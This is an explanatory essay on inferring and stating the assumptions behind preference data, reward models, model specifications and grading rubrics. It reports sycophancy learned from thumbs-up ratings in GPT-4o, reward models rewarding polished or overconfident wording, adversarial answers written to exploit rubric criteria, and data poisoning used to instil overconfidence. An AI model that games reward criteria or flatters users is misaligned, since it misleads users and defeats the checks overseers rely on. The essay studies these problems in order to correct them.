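A developer can check for such gaps in the data. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a dataset's *measurable* preferences, the ways in which its paired answers differ, from its *expressed* preferences, the differences that predict which answer people chose. If both answers in every pair are equally religious, for example, a developer can't tell from the dataset whether raters want religious answers.

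Their method has three steps.

1. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe each difference using about four features out of a possible 32.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another language model applies the description to 300 more pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match.
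3. A statistical model estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, holding the answer's length constant.

The researchers applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. On LMArena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, even though the refusals were often correct responses to toxic requests. Raters in Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness had the opposite preference, and complying with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance by 14 points. Developers often mix such datasets, and so combine two theories of what a good answer is without choosing between them.

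Some raters had explained their choices in writing, but the method never used those explanations. In 60% of 5,000 pairs, the explanation matched at least one feature the method had found in that pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features it had not found there. Predictions based on the features also achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. But the researchers warn that a feature may predict choices without having caused them.

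In "constitutional" training, a language model judges answers according to a list of written principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from the judgements and looks for principles that would reproduce them. A language model receives each pair of answers with the rater's choice and suggests rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The software groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining rule to the whole dataset, and the rules that agree with the raters most often become the constitution.

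The researchers first tested the method on made-up choices that followed known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon to raspberry ice cream. It often recovered rules close to the originals. In a harder test, they reversed every choice in a set of real comparisons. GPT-4o matched only 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution, but 66% with one derived from 65 other reversed pairs. GPT-3.5, an older model, did no better than chance with the same principles. The effect of a written principle therefore depends on the model that interprets it.

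Findeis and colleagues say that a constitution loses information and that other constitutions could fit the same data. For example, if the chosen answers are usually both longer and more detailed, "choose the longer answer" and "choose the more detailed answer" might reproduce the raters' choices equally well, although only the second is a sensible rule for a chatbot.

Both methods describe what raters have in common. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tries to isolate individual tastes by splitting each rater's reward into a part that everyone shares and a personal departure from it. In artificial data with built-in personal tastes, a rater's own reward predicted their choices about 40 percentage points better than another person's did. In two real datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, it did not predict them reliably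 better. The method did detect an artificial preference that the researchers added to PRISM, so it would probably have found strong individual tastes of that kind, but it could have missed weaker ones, especially if raters were inconsistent. Movva and colleagues did find one modest difference in Community Alignment. Most raters prefer lists to paragraphs, but they estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs.

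Eldagla and colleagues also found a problem with labelling what a reward model has learned. Researchers often have a language model write texts that do and don't express some concept, then look for the difference between the two sets inside the reward model. The result depended on which language model wrote the texts, and this effect was larger than the associations the researchers were trying to measure. Someone using this technique could conclude that a reward model favours a value when the evidence mostly reflects how another model writes about it.

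### Changing one thing at a time

Experiments can separate features that usually occur together. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with two answers that a reward model has scored differently. A language model, the "explainer", generates a possible reason for the difference, such as a friendlier tone. Another language model adds this feature to the low-scoring answer and removes it from the high-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the low score rises and the high score falls. The researchers trained the explainer to generate better explanations, using explanations that passed and others that failed.

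They tested the trained explainers on new pairs scored by three reward models. Between 38% and 48% of the explanations passed in both directions, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training. If rewriting moved scores up or down at random, about 25% would pass. The explainers therefore identify real influences fairly often, but a developer who trusted an explanation without running the experiment would be wrong more than half the time.

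One reward model gave higher scores to polished language. In the paper's example, a user asks how accurate a computer model will be, and "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%", which adds no information. The reward model also favoured more assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty, even though the precision might have no basis. These preferences are hard to trace to a single theory of good advice, except perhaps that raters trust people who sound like experts.

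The researchers then trained the reward model on examples in which a worse answer had these superficial qualities. Its score on a test of resistance to such qualities rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement came from more training. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found continuing problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence even in five high-quality reward models.

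These experiments show which changes to an answer alter a reward model's score, but the people whose choices trained the model may have chosen answers for other reasons. A developer could check by showing the rewritten answers to raters, though this would require collecting new data.

### Letting people correct the inference

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out in *From Weights to Words* that a student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, and probably doesn't care that Brown comes first in the alphabet. Nothing in a standard preference model favours one explanation over the other.

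Their method has a language model write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses these reasons into a short list of named dimensions. For films, the ten dimensions include emotional depth and suspense. The language model compares options on each dimension, and the software learns to estimate an option's scores from its description. When someone chooses a film, the software can show what it infers, such as that they love emotional films, and the person can correct it.

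In two experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films, each making 20 choices. Using only the named dimensions, rather than the same number of random ones, improved predictions of people's other choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The table shows what people's corrections added.

| How people could correct the program | Moral dilemmas | Films |
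|---|---|---|
| Accept or remove each inference | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Choose a level, from "skip" to "love" | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

People who accepted or removed inferences about films preferred the summary that included their corrections, although it predicted their choices no better. They may have recognised and approved of their own edits, or described the viewer they would like to be. The summary may also have been right about their tastes, and 20 choices were too few to show it. A person's agreement that a description fits them is weak evidence that it explains their behaviour.

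The method deals with the alphabet problem by assuming a theory of what people care about. The reasons come from a language model, which has learned from human writing that students choose universities for their classes. This theory is usually a good guide, and it is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said any such inference needs. But the researchers acknowledge that the dimensions may carry the language model's biases. If the model leaves out a reason that matters to someone, that person can't add it by editing the list.

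### How much fits into words

All these methods except scoring single words rely on describing preferences in language. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much such descriptions leave out. They collected 317 million real judgements of 2.8 million texts, such as votes for jokes, prizes for papers and decisions to accept computer code, and turned these judgements into 42 prediction tasks.

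For each task, they trained one model on scores for written criteria, such as "no stumbles read aloud" for a story. Some criteria were checked by programs and others by a language model. They trained a "full" model on the texts themselves as well. Each model's accuracy is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser, so guessing gives 0.5, and

share captured by words = (accuracy with written criteria − 0.5) / (accuracy of the full model − 0.5)

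For votes on stories on the Reddit forum WritingPrompts, the accuracies were 0.665 and, for the full model, 0.792. Subtracting the 0.5 expected by chance from each gives a share of 0.165/0.292, or about 57%. That share covers only the preference the full model could predict, and much of what decides whether a story wins votes remains unpredictable.

| Field | Share captured by words | Results for particular tasks |
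|---|---|---|
| Journalism and law | At least 85% | |
| Mathematics | At least 85% | As low as 74% |
| Computer code | At least 85% | As low as 72% |
| Humour | About 85% | This figure is for votes on Reddit jokes |
| Creative writing | 61–66% | 57% for readers' votes, 100% for best-of lists |
| Peer review | 61–66% | 64% for prizes, 61% for acceptance, 58% for citations |

The figures of at least 85% for mathematics and code are presumably averages, since some of their tasks fall well below that. The paper's introduction groups humour with creative writing and peer review, where words capture 61% to 85%, but the paper also calls humour highly articulable and reports the 85% for jokes. The numbers are compatible if humour is at the top of that range, and the detailed results support the more favourable description. For humour, programs could check only about a third of what the written criteria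 captured, the lowest proportion of any field. A language model can judge whether a joke has a good twist, but it is hard to write a program that does.

The researchers tried several ways to close the gaps. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised accuracy from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimate that unlimited criteria would raise it only to 0.668. Better instructions, stronger judges and other ways of combining the criteria also helped little. They removed misleading clues such as the time of posting, but they may have missed others, which would make the full model look better than it should. They don't claim to have shown that the remaining gap comes from knowledge people have but can't express.

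These judgements come from readers, editors and reviewers, so the percentages may not apply to paid raters comparing chatbot answers. The results still suggest that a written summary of a preference dataset will be more complete for some subjects than others. A developer could measure this by comparing the summary's predictions with those of a full reward model.

### A preference and its justification

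Even a complete description of a preference would not show whether the preference is a good guide to anything else. For example, someone could list every feature that gets a scientific paper cited without learning whether citations measure research quality.

Suppose raters choose the more confident of two answers 70% of the time. The standard formula gives confidence a bonus of about 0.85 points. One theory is that confident answers are usually correct and raters can tell. Another is that raters can't tell and simply like the tone. Both theories predict the same choices and the same reward model, and every method described here would show that confidence raises the score. To distinguish between them, a developer could fact-check 100 pairs in which exactly one answer is correct. If the confident answer is correct in only 50 pairs but raters choose it in 70, they are responding at least partly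 to tone.

The same applies to preferences that researchers have actually found.

| Finding | A theory that would justify rewarding it | Evidence that would test the theory |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena users vote against refusals | Users can judge whether the help they ask for is harmful | What people do with the answers |
| Polished language raises a score | Careful wording goes with careful thinking | Error rates in polished and plain answers |
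| Llama models rank freedom above love | People who use the chatbot have the same priorities | A survey of those people |
| Mentioning sustainability lowers an answer's chances | Raters found it irrelevant to their questions | Raters' choices on questions where it matters |

The last finding comes from Community Alignment, where emphasising sustainability reduced an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability had little to do with the questions. They also note that 75% of the raters describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning, which counts against reading the result as indifference to the environment. A reward model may still learn to penalise the subject everywhere, including in answers to people who ask how to reduce their emissions.

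The researchers found the penalty with their software, but they explained it by reading the answers and drawing on what they knew about the raters. Raters' written reasons and the corrections in *From Weights to Words* come closest to supplying a theory directly. They can show that a rater chose an answer because it sounded expert, but whether sounding expert is a sign of being right depends on facts outside the dataset. None of the methods can establish those facts, but they can help a developer work out which ones to look for.

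A developer can also act on a finding without a theory of why raters made their choices. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) search preference data for unwanted concepts before training. One remedy is to subtract a multiple of the concept's score from the reward. In tests, they altered about 5% of the training data to teach a model traits such as overconfidence, and their remedies substantially reduced most of these traits. Movva and colleagues used their method to find LMArena votes against refusals, but they had to decide for themselves that these votes were wrong. After they reversed up to 1,000 of them, a reward model trained on the relabeled data chose the safe answer in 46% of test cases, up from 9%, and did no worse on other subjects.

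## Can specifications, rubrics and records state assumptions in advance?

Movva and colleagues found and reversed the votes against refusals after people had cast them. A developer can also write down what a model should do, and why, before training starts. Companies now do this in specifications and in rubrics, which list the criteria for grading a model's answers. Outsiders can read both without interpretability software. But the writers of a rule can rely on a theory about people without mentioning it.

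### Rules with reasons and rules without

The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override the "root" rules, such as the ban on helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Guidelines have the least authority, and a user can override them without meaning to, as when a request for a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

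Many of these rules are value judgements, but some depend on empirical claims about people.

| Rule | Reason OpenAI gives | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Don't ask for permission at every trivial step | Users may get into the habit of approving everything | Vary the number of requests, slip in a harmful one and count who approves it |
| Let businesses that build on the model restrict it as they like, within limits | Those that restrict users too much will be less competitive | See whether users leave the more restrictive products |
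| Don't be sycophantic | Sycophancy "erodes trust" | Measure users' trust over several months |
| Translate or summarise dangerous text that a user supplies | The user already has the text, so the added risk is minimal | Ask experts what a translation lets people do that they couldn't do before |
| Don't undermine users' desire for human relationships | None | Compare how often users see friends after months with differently designed chatbots |
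| Help distressed users feel heard instead of trying to fix the problem | None | Compare how people are doing some weeks after each approach |
| Express uncertainty in words, not percentages, unless asked | None | See which helps people make better decisions |

A critic has to guess at the theory behind the last three rules, though the rules may well be good ones. For relationships, there is a clue in one of OpenAI's sample answers, which warns a user that cutting off all their friends might leave them lonelier in the long run.

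When a rule comes with a stated reason, others can criticise the reason. OpenAI's claim that sycophancy erodes trust conflicts with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people trusted the flattering chatbot more. If flattery does erode trust, it must take longer than one conversation. The rule against sycophancy is probably still worth keeping, because the flattered participants were less willing to apologise or make amends, which is a better reason than the one OpenAI gives.

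The claim about competition is also doubtful. OpenAI notes in the same document that users may not know about a business's instructions to the model. In one example, a shop tells its chatbot not to bring up other shops' products. A customer who doesn't know about this instruction has no reason to go elsewhere over it, so businesses can lose customers only over the restrictions that people notice.

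OpenAI also tells the model to assume, unless evidence suggests otherwise, that users have a "weak preference" for kindness, the pursuit of truth and the flourishing of humanity. Armstrong and Mindermann thought any system needs this kind of normative assumption to interpret what people want. Developers rarely write such assumptions down. A survey could test whether most people have these preferences, but not whether a chatbot should give the benefit of the doubt to those who don't.

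### Time well spent with a chatbot

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the specification as a commitment to optimise for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The relevant clause of the October 2025 version ruled out pursuing revenue but did not mention time. The newer wording addresses engagement, but applying it requires a theory of which time is beneficial.

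Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes closer to stating such a theory. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to. As with social media, return visits alone don't show which reason applies, so a company would need other evidence, such as whether people who give up the chatbot for a month are glad they did.

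The constitution also contains a theory about how models learn. Anthropic generally prefers explaining its values to imposing strict rules, partly because it thinks training a model on a narrow rule can teach it a broader lesson. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on the rule alone and another on the rule with its reasons, then comparing how they behave on unrelated subjects.

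References to science can be too general to test. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes the company's principles for users aged 13 to 17 as "grounded in developmental science". Psychologists could test a more specific claim, for instance that 14-year-olds are more likely than adults to follow a chatbot's bad advice.

OpenAI tests whether its models obey the specification. Guo and Wolfe (2026) introduced a set of test scenarios that OpenAI says covers as many of the document's statements as possible with a small number of examples. A high score means that the model follows the rules, but doesn't show that the theories behind them are true. A chatbot could follow an instruction to help every distressed user feel heard and still leave them worse off than if it had given practical advice.

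### Who can change the text

In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. Their views largely agreed with its specification, and the company revised some passages where they differed. OpenAI sought out people who would probably never have read the specification if it had only published it and invited comments.

Outsiders can influence the document, but they have no vote on it, and the company still decides which views to act on. After the first version came out in May 2024, many users and developers supported a "grown-up mode" that would allow erotica. OpenAI was still exploring the idea in October 2025, and the general restriction remained in force. Anyone who works at OpenAI can propose a change, and OpenAI says that staff from a range of departments approve the final text.

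A survey can reasonably show whether people want a chatbot to write erotica, but finding out whether frequent requests for permission make users careless takes an experiment. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay about ChatGPT users' emotional connections with the chatbot, promises more social science research and says the findings will inform the specification. Such research could supply the missing reason for the rule about human relationships, or a reason to change it.

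### How a rubric becomes a reward

A specification is too general to grade a particular answer, so developers increasingly use rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how rubrics developed from a way to evaluate language models into a way to train them. Some rubrics contain yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer names a source, while others use a scale to grade qualities such as clarity.

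In a common arrangement, a second language model, the judge, reads an answer and scores it on each criterion. If s₁ is the score on the first criterion and w₁ is that criterion's weight, and so on, then

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The model in training writes several answers, the judge scores them, and the training software makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

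Consider again the user who has just lost their job. Suppose a judge gives two answers these marks out of 10.

| | Informative | Supportive | Actionable | Reward with weights 6, 2, 2 | Reward with weights 2, 6, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer about unemployment benefits | 9 | 3 | 6 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Sympathetic answer | 5 | 9 | 6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |

The first set of weights trains the chatbot to explain benefits, and the second trains it to console. Choosing between them involves both a value judgement and an empirical theory about what helps people who have just lost a job.

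The choice of criteria also reflects a theory. If the rubric omits accuracy, the developer is assuming that informative answers are usually correct. The judging model adds assumptions too, because its scores for "supportive" depend on what it has learned to associate with the word. Replacing the judge therefore changes the reward, even if the rubric stays the same.

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, treat weights as "a testable claim about relative importance". They borrow a measure from the psychologist C. H. Lawshe, who in 1975 proposed asking a panel of experts whether each item in a test is essential. If n of N experts say yes, then

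content validity ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

With five experts, a criterion that four consider essential gets a ratio of 0.6, and one that only two consider essential gets −0.2. If the weights are sensible, criteria with higher ratios should generally have larger weights. In 10 of 48 rubrics written by human experts, criteria with higher ratios tended to have smaller weights.

A rubric can give a high score to an answer that fails at the most important thing. If a rubric for medical advice gives 2 points out of 10 for the correct dose and 8 for clear writing and a friendly tone, an answer with a dangerous dose can still score 80%.

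However, a language model, GPT-5.5, simulated the panel in this study. It generated five fictional experts for each task, such as a cardiologist and a paramedic, and judged the criteria on their behalf. In the 10 "backwards" rubrics, then, the model's judgments conflicted with those of the human experts who wrote the rubrics, and the humans may have been right. A panel of real experts would be a better check.

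Aich and colleagues also made 720 faulty versions of good rubrics to test whether their measures would detect the faults. A simple statistical model used the changes in these measures to identify which of eight faults each rubric had, and it was right 75% of the time. A language model that read the rubrics was right only 57% of the time, and it recognised just 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. Designers could inflate a rubric's relevance score by merging several criteria into one, even though this makes the rubric harder to apply.

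### Testing a rubric as a measuring instrument

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics more broadly in *PReMISE*. They give the example of a rubric that requires a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer. A judge using it might give a high mark to a fluent reply giving customers 60 days to return electronics, when the shop's policy allows 30. The researchers want developers to repair the rubric when this happens.

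One study compared six ways of producing a rubric, using four datasets of people's choices between answers. The six included Inverse Constitutional AI and the study's own method, which has a language model list 5 to 15 differences between the two answers in each pair, then merges similar differences. On one dataset, merging reduced 3,151 suggested differences to 20 criteria.

They tested four properties of each rubric.

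| Property | How they tested it |
|---|---|
| Structure | Three language models checked whether each criterion covers one clearly defined behaviour that a judge can observe |
| Reliability | They looked for changes in the results when they used another judge, ran the same judge again or reworded the rubric |
| Fit with preferences | They checked how well a judge using the rubric predicted which answer people chose |
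| Resistance to exploitation | A language model wrote answers designed to score well while violating the purpose of a criterion |

For the last test, a separate model judged whether each high-scoring answer was genuine or an exploit, without seeing the score or the strategy behind the answer. If the attacking model makes 100 attempts, 60 score highly and 46 of those are exploits, the rubric's failure rate is 46%.

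Of the methods compared, AgentEval, which derives criteria from a task description, produced the most agreement between judges. Auto-Rubric, which derives them from people's choices, was the hardest to exploit, with a failure rate of 30%. It also predicted those choices best, at 68.7%. Agreement between judges did not guarantee resistance to exploitation, because the same trick can work on several judges.

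Roy and colleagues then tried two kinds of repair. Dropping criteria that didn't favour the answers people chose raised the accuracy of predictions from 65.0% to 68.6%. Rewriting criteria to close loopholes, for instance by adding a clause about what not to reward, lowered the success rate of attempts to exploit the rubrics from 46.4% to 36.0%, with almost no loss of agreement between judges.

The first repair also depends on the theory that people's choices show which answer is better. Suppose a rubric includes "does not flatter the user", and raters usually prefer flattery. The answers they chose will score badly on that criterion, so the repair will remove the criterion. The rubric will then predict choices better but will lose its only protection against sycophancy. To avoid this, a developer would need evidence of answer quality that doesn't come from raters' choices.

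### The objection to fixed texts

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, doubts that any fixed statement of values can keep a highly capable, autonomous system aligned with people's values, however well its authors test it. He has three reasons:

1. Facts about what people choose don't establish what a system ought to do. A rater may choose an answer out of moral conviction, on a whim or by mistake, and the record looks the same each time.
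2. Some values have no common scale. This is the view of the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, and it resembles Chang's idea of a hard choice. A constitution that says "be helpful" and "be harmless" only states a conflict between the two, and the model still has to settle each case.
3. AI systems change the world that the text was written for. Someone might require an assistant to get users' consent, meaning their explicit approval. If people later become emotionally attached to the assistant, they may approve things they would once have refused. The rule's authors never had to decide whether that counts as consent.

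Spizzirri argues that the usual remedies undermine one another. More data about people's choices doesn't help if those choices reflect conflicting values, and neither does keeping several objectives side by side if the meaning of each one changes.

Companies do revise their texts. OpenAI compares its specification to a written constitution that needs rulings on new cases, and counts the ability to revise it as one of three criteria for success. Spizzirri agrees that updating is the right direction, but he thinks it only replaces one fixed text with another, which the system treats as a target until the next revision. He wants systems whose values develop continuously through their dealings with people, but concedes that nobody knows whether this is possible.

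His second point is persuasive about vague principles, but a specification can be more precise. OpenAI says its specification should "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language". For example, OpenAI notes that honesty can conflict with warmth, and it forbids white lies. Berlin might call that choice arbitrary, but someone who thinks a kind chatbot should tell a grieving user a white lie can see exactly which rule to argue against.

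Spizzirri's alternative would make this harder, because a system whose values changed continuously would have no fixed version for a critic to examine or a regulator to test. His argument also has less force against a text's empirical assumptions. For example, an experiment could test whether frequent requests for permission make users careless, without deriving an "ought" from an "is". The answer might change as people get used to AI, so the experiment would be worth repeating. Spizzirri accepts that fixed texts are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor.

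### A record for one assumption

A specification can also leave out the assumptions that matter most in training. OpenAI deliberately avoids tying its specification to the details of how it trains models. A reader could not have learned from its rules, including the one against sycophancy, that OpenAI was about to reward GPT-4o for users' thumbs-up ratings.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers document such decisions in a Reward Report. The report describes what they chose to optimise and why, what effects they expect and how they will monitor them. The designers update it as the system changes, so that others can compare the expected effects with what happened.

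A developer could add a short record for each disputed assumption. Here is one for thumbs-up ratings.

| Entry | Thumbs-up ratings as a measure of help |
|---|---|
| Construct | The answer leaves the user better able to do or decide what they came for |
| Proxy | The user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
| Measurement assumption | Users approve more often of answers that help them, whatever the subject, and the users who click are like those who don't |
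| Rival theory | Users approve of answers that agree with them or sound expert |
| Evidence so far | OpenAI withdrew a model trained partly on these ratings because it was sycophantic, and in experiments people rated flattering replies more highly |
| Test | Give users a frank or an agreeable answer at random, record their ratings, and ask three weeks later whether the answer helped |
| Effect on the system if the assumption is false | The chatbot learns to flatter, and any release test that relies on ratings will pass it |
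| Response agreed in advance | Stop using the ratings as a reward for the kinds of request that fail the test |

Suppose 80% of users approve of agreeable answers to questions about personal disputes and 65% approve of frank ones. Three weeks later, 50% say the agreeable answers helped and 70% say the frank ones did. The answers with the higher ratings then helped fewer users, and the developer should stop using ratings as the reward for this kind of question. The same test might show that ratings work well for computer code, because a user soon finds out whether a program runs.

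Users' later answers are also only a proxy, since someone who never apologised to a friend may still think the chatbot was right. Where possible, the developer should also use outcomes that don't depend on the user's opinion, such as whether a tax form was accepted.

The part of the assumption about who clicks needs a separate test. Suppose 10,000 people read an answer, 200 click thumbs-up and 50 click thumbs-down. Approval is 80%, but only 2.5% of readers clicked. If the answer helped everyone who clicked thumbs-up and half of those who didn't click, it helped about 51% of readers. The developer could ask a random sample of the readers who didn't click whether the answer helped them.

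A company could fill in such a record with a weak rival theory and a test it is sure to pass. Someone who believes the rival theory should therefore write the entry on it, and the company should agree on the test and how it will respond to the results before seeing them. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires something similar for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and policing. Article 10 requires developers to formulate their assumptions, particularly about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. Under Annex IV, they must also document what they designed the system to optimise for, and the reasons and assumptions behind the main design choices. A company that uses past arrests to predict crime would have to explain what it assumes an arrest represents.

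These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. The Act does not list social media feeds as high-risk, so these duties do not require a platform to justify its use of clicks. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had a separate duty to document what they designed a model to optimise for.

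This documentation is mainly for regulators, so the people a system affects may never see it. The Act also doesn't require the developer to name a rival theory. A company could write that it assumes arrests represent offending, without mentioning that criminologists disagree.

### Whether disclosure works

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

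The law applies only to tools that largely replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a report uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or is ignoring the law.

Even full compliance would reveal little about the theory in a hiring tool. The audits compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races or gives them high scores. They don't test whether its scores identify good employees, so a tool that chose people at random would probably pass.

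Voluntary disclosure has similar gaps. A model card is a short document in which developers describe a model and its limits. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most often and were much less likely to complete those on limitations and evaluation.

Publishing an assumption also doesn't ensure that anyone will debate it, or that a debate will change it.

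| Assumption | Visible | Debated | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical bills measure illness | Yes, an industry report compared products by how well they predicted costs | Widely, after the 2019 study of racial bias | The manufacturer worked on a label that included chronic conditions |
| Removal from home measures maltreatment | Yes, Allegheny County published its methods | Yes, by auditors and researchers | No sign of a new target, and the county now calls the outcome "harm" |
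| Replies show what users want to see | Yes, Twitter published its weights in 2023 | Yes, by researchers | A reply went from 27 times the weight of a like to 10 times, for reasons that aren't clear |
| Thumbs-up ratings measure help | Only after the sycophantic update to GPT-4o | Yes | OpenAI withdrew the update |

The cost label was not secret before 2019, but serious debate began only when Obermeyer and colleagues checked it against medical records. If the assumption had been written down, the software's customers would have known what to check, but they would still have needed medical records to check it.
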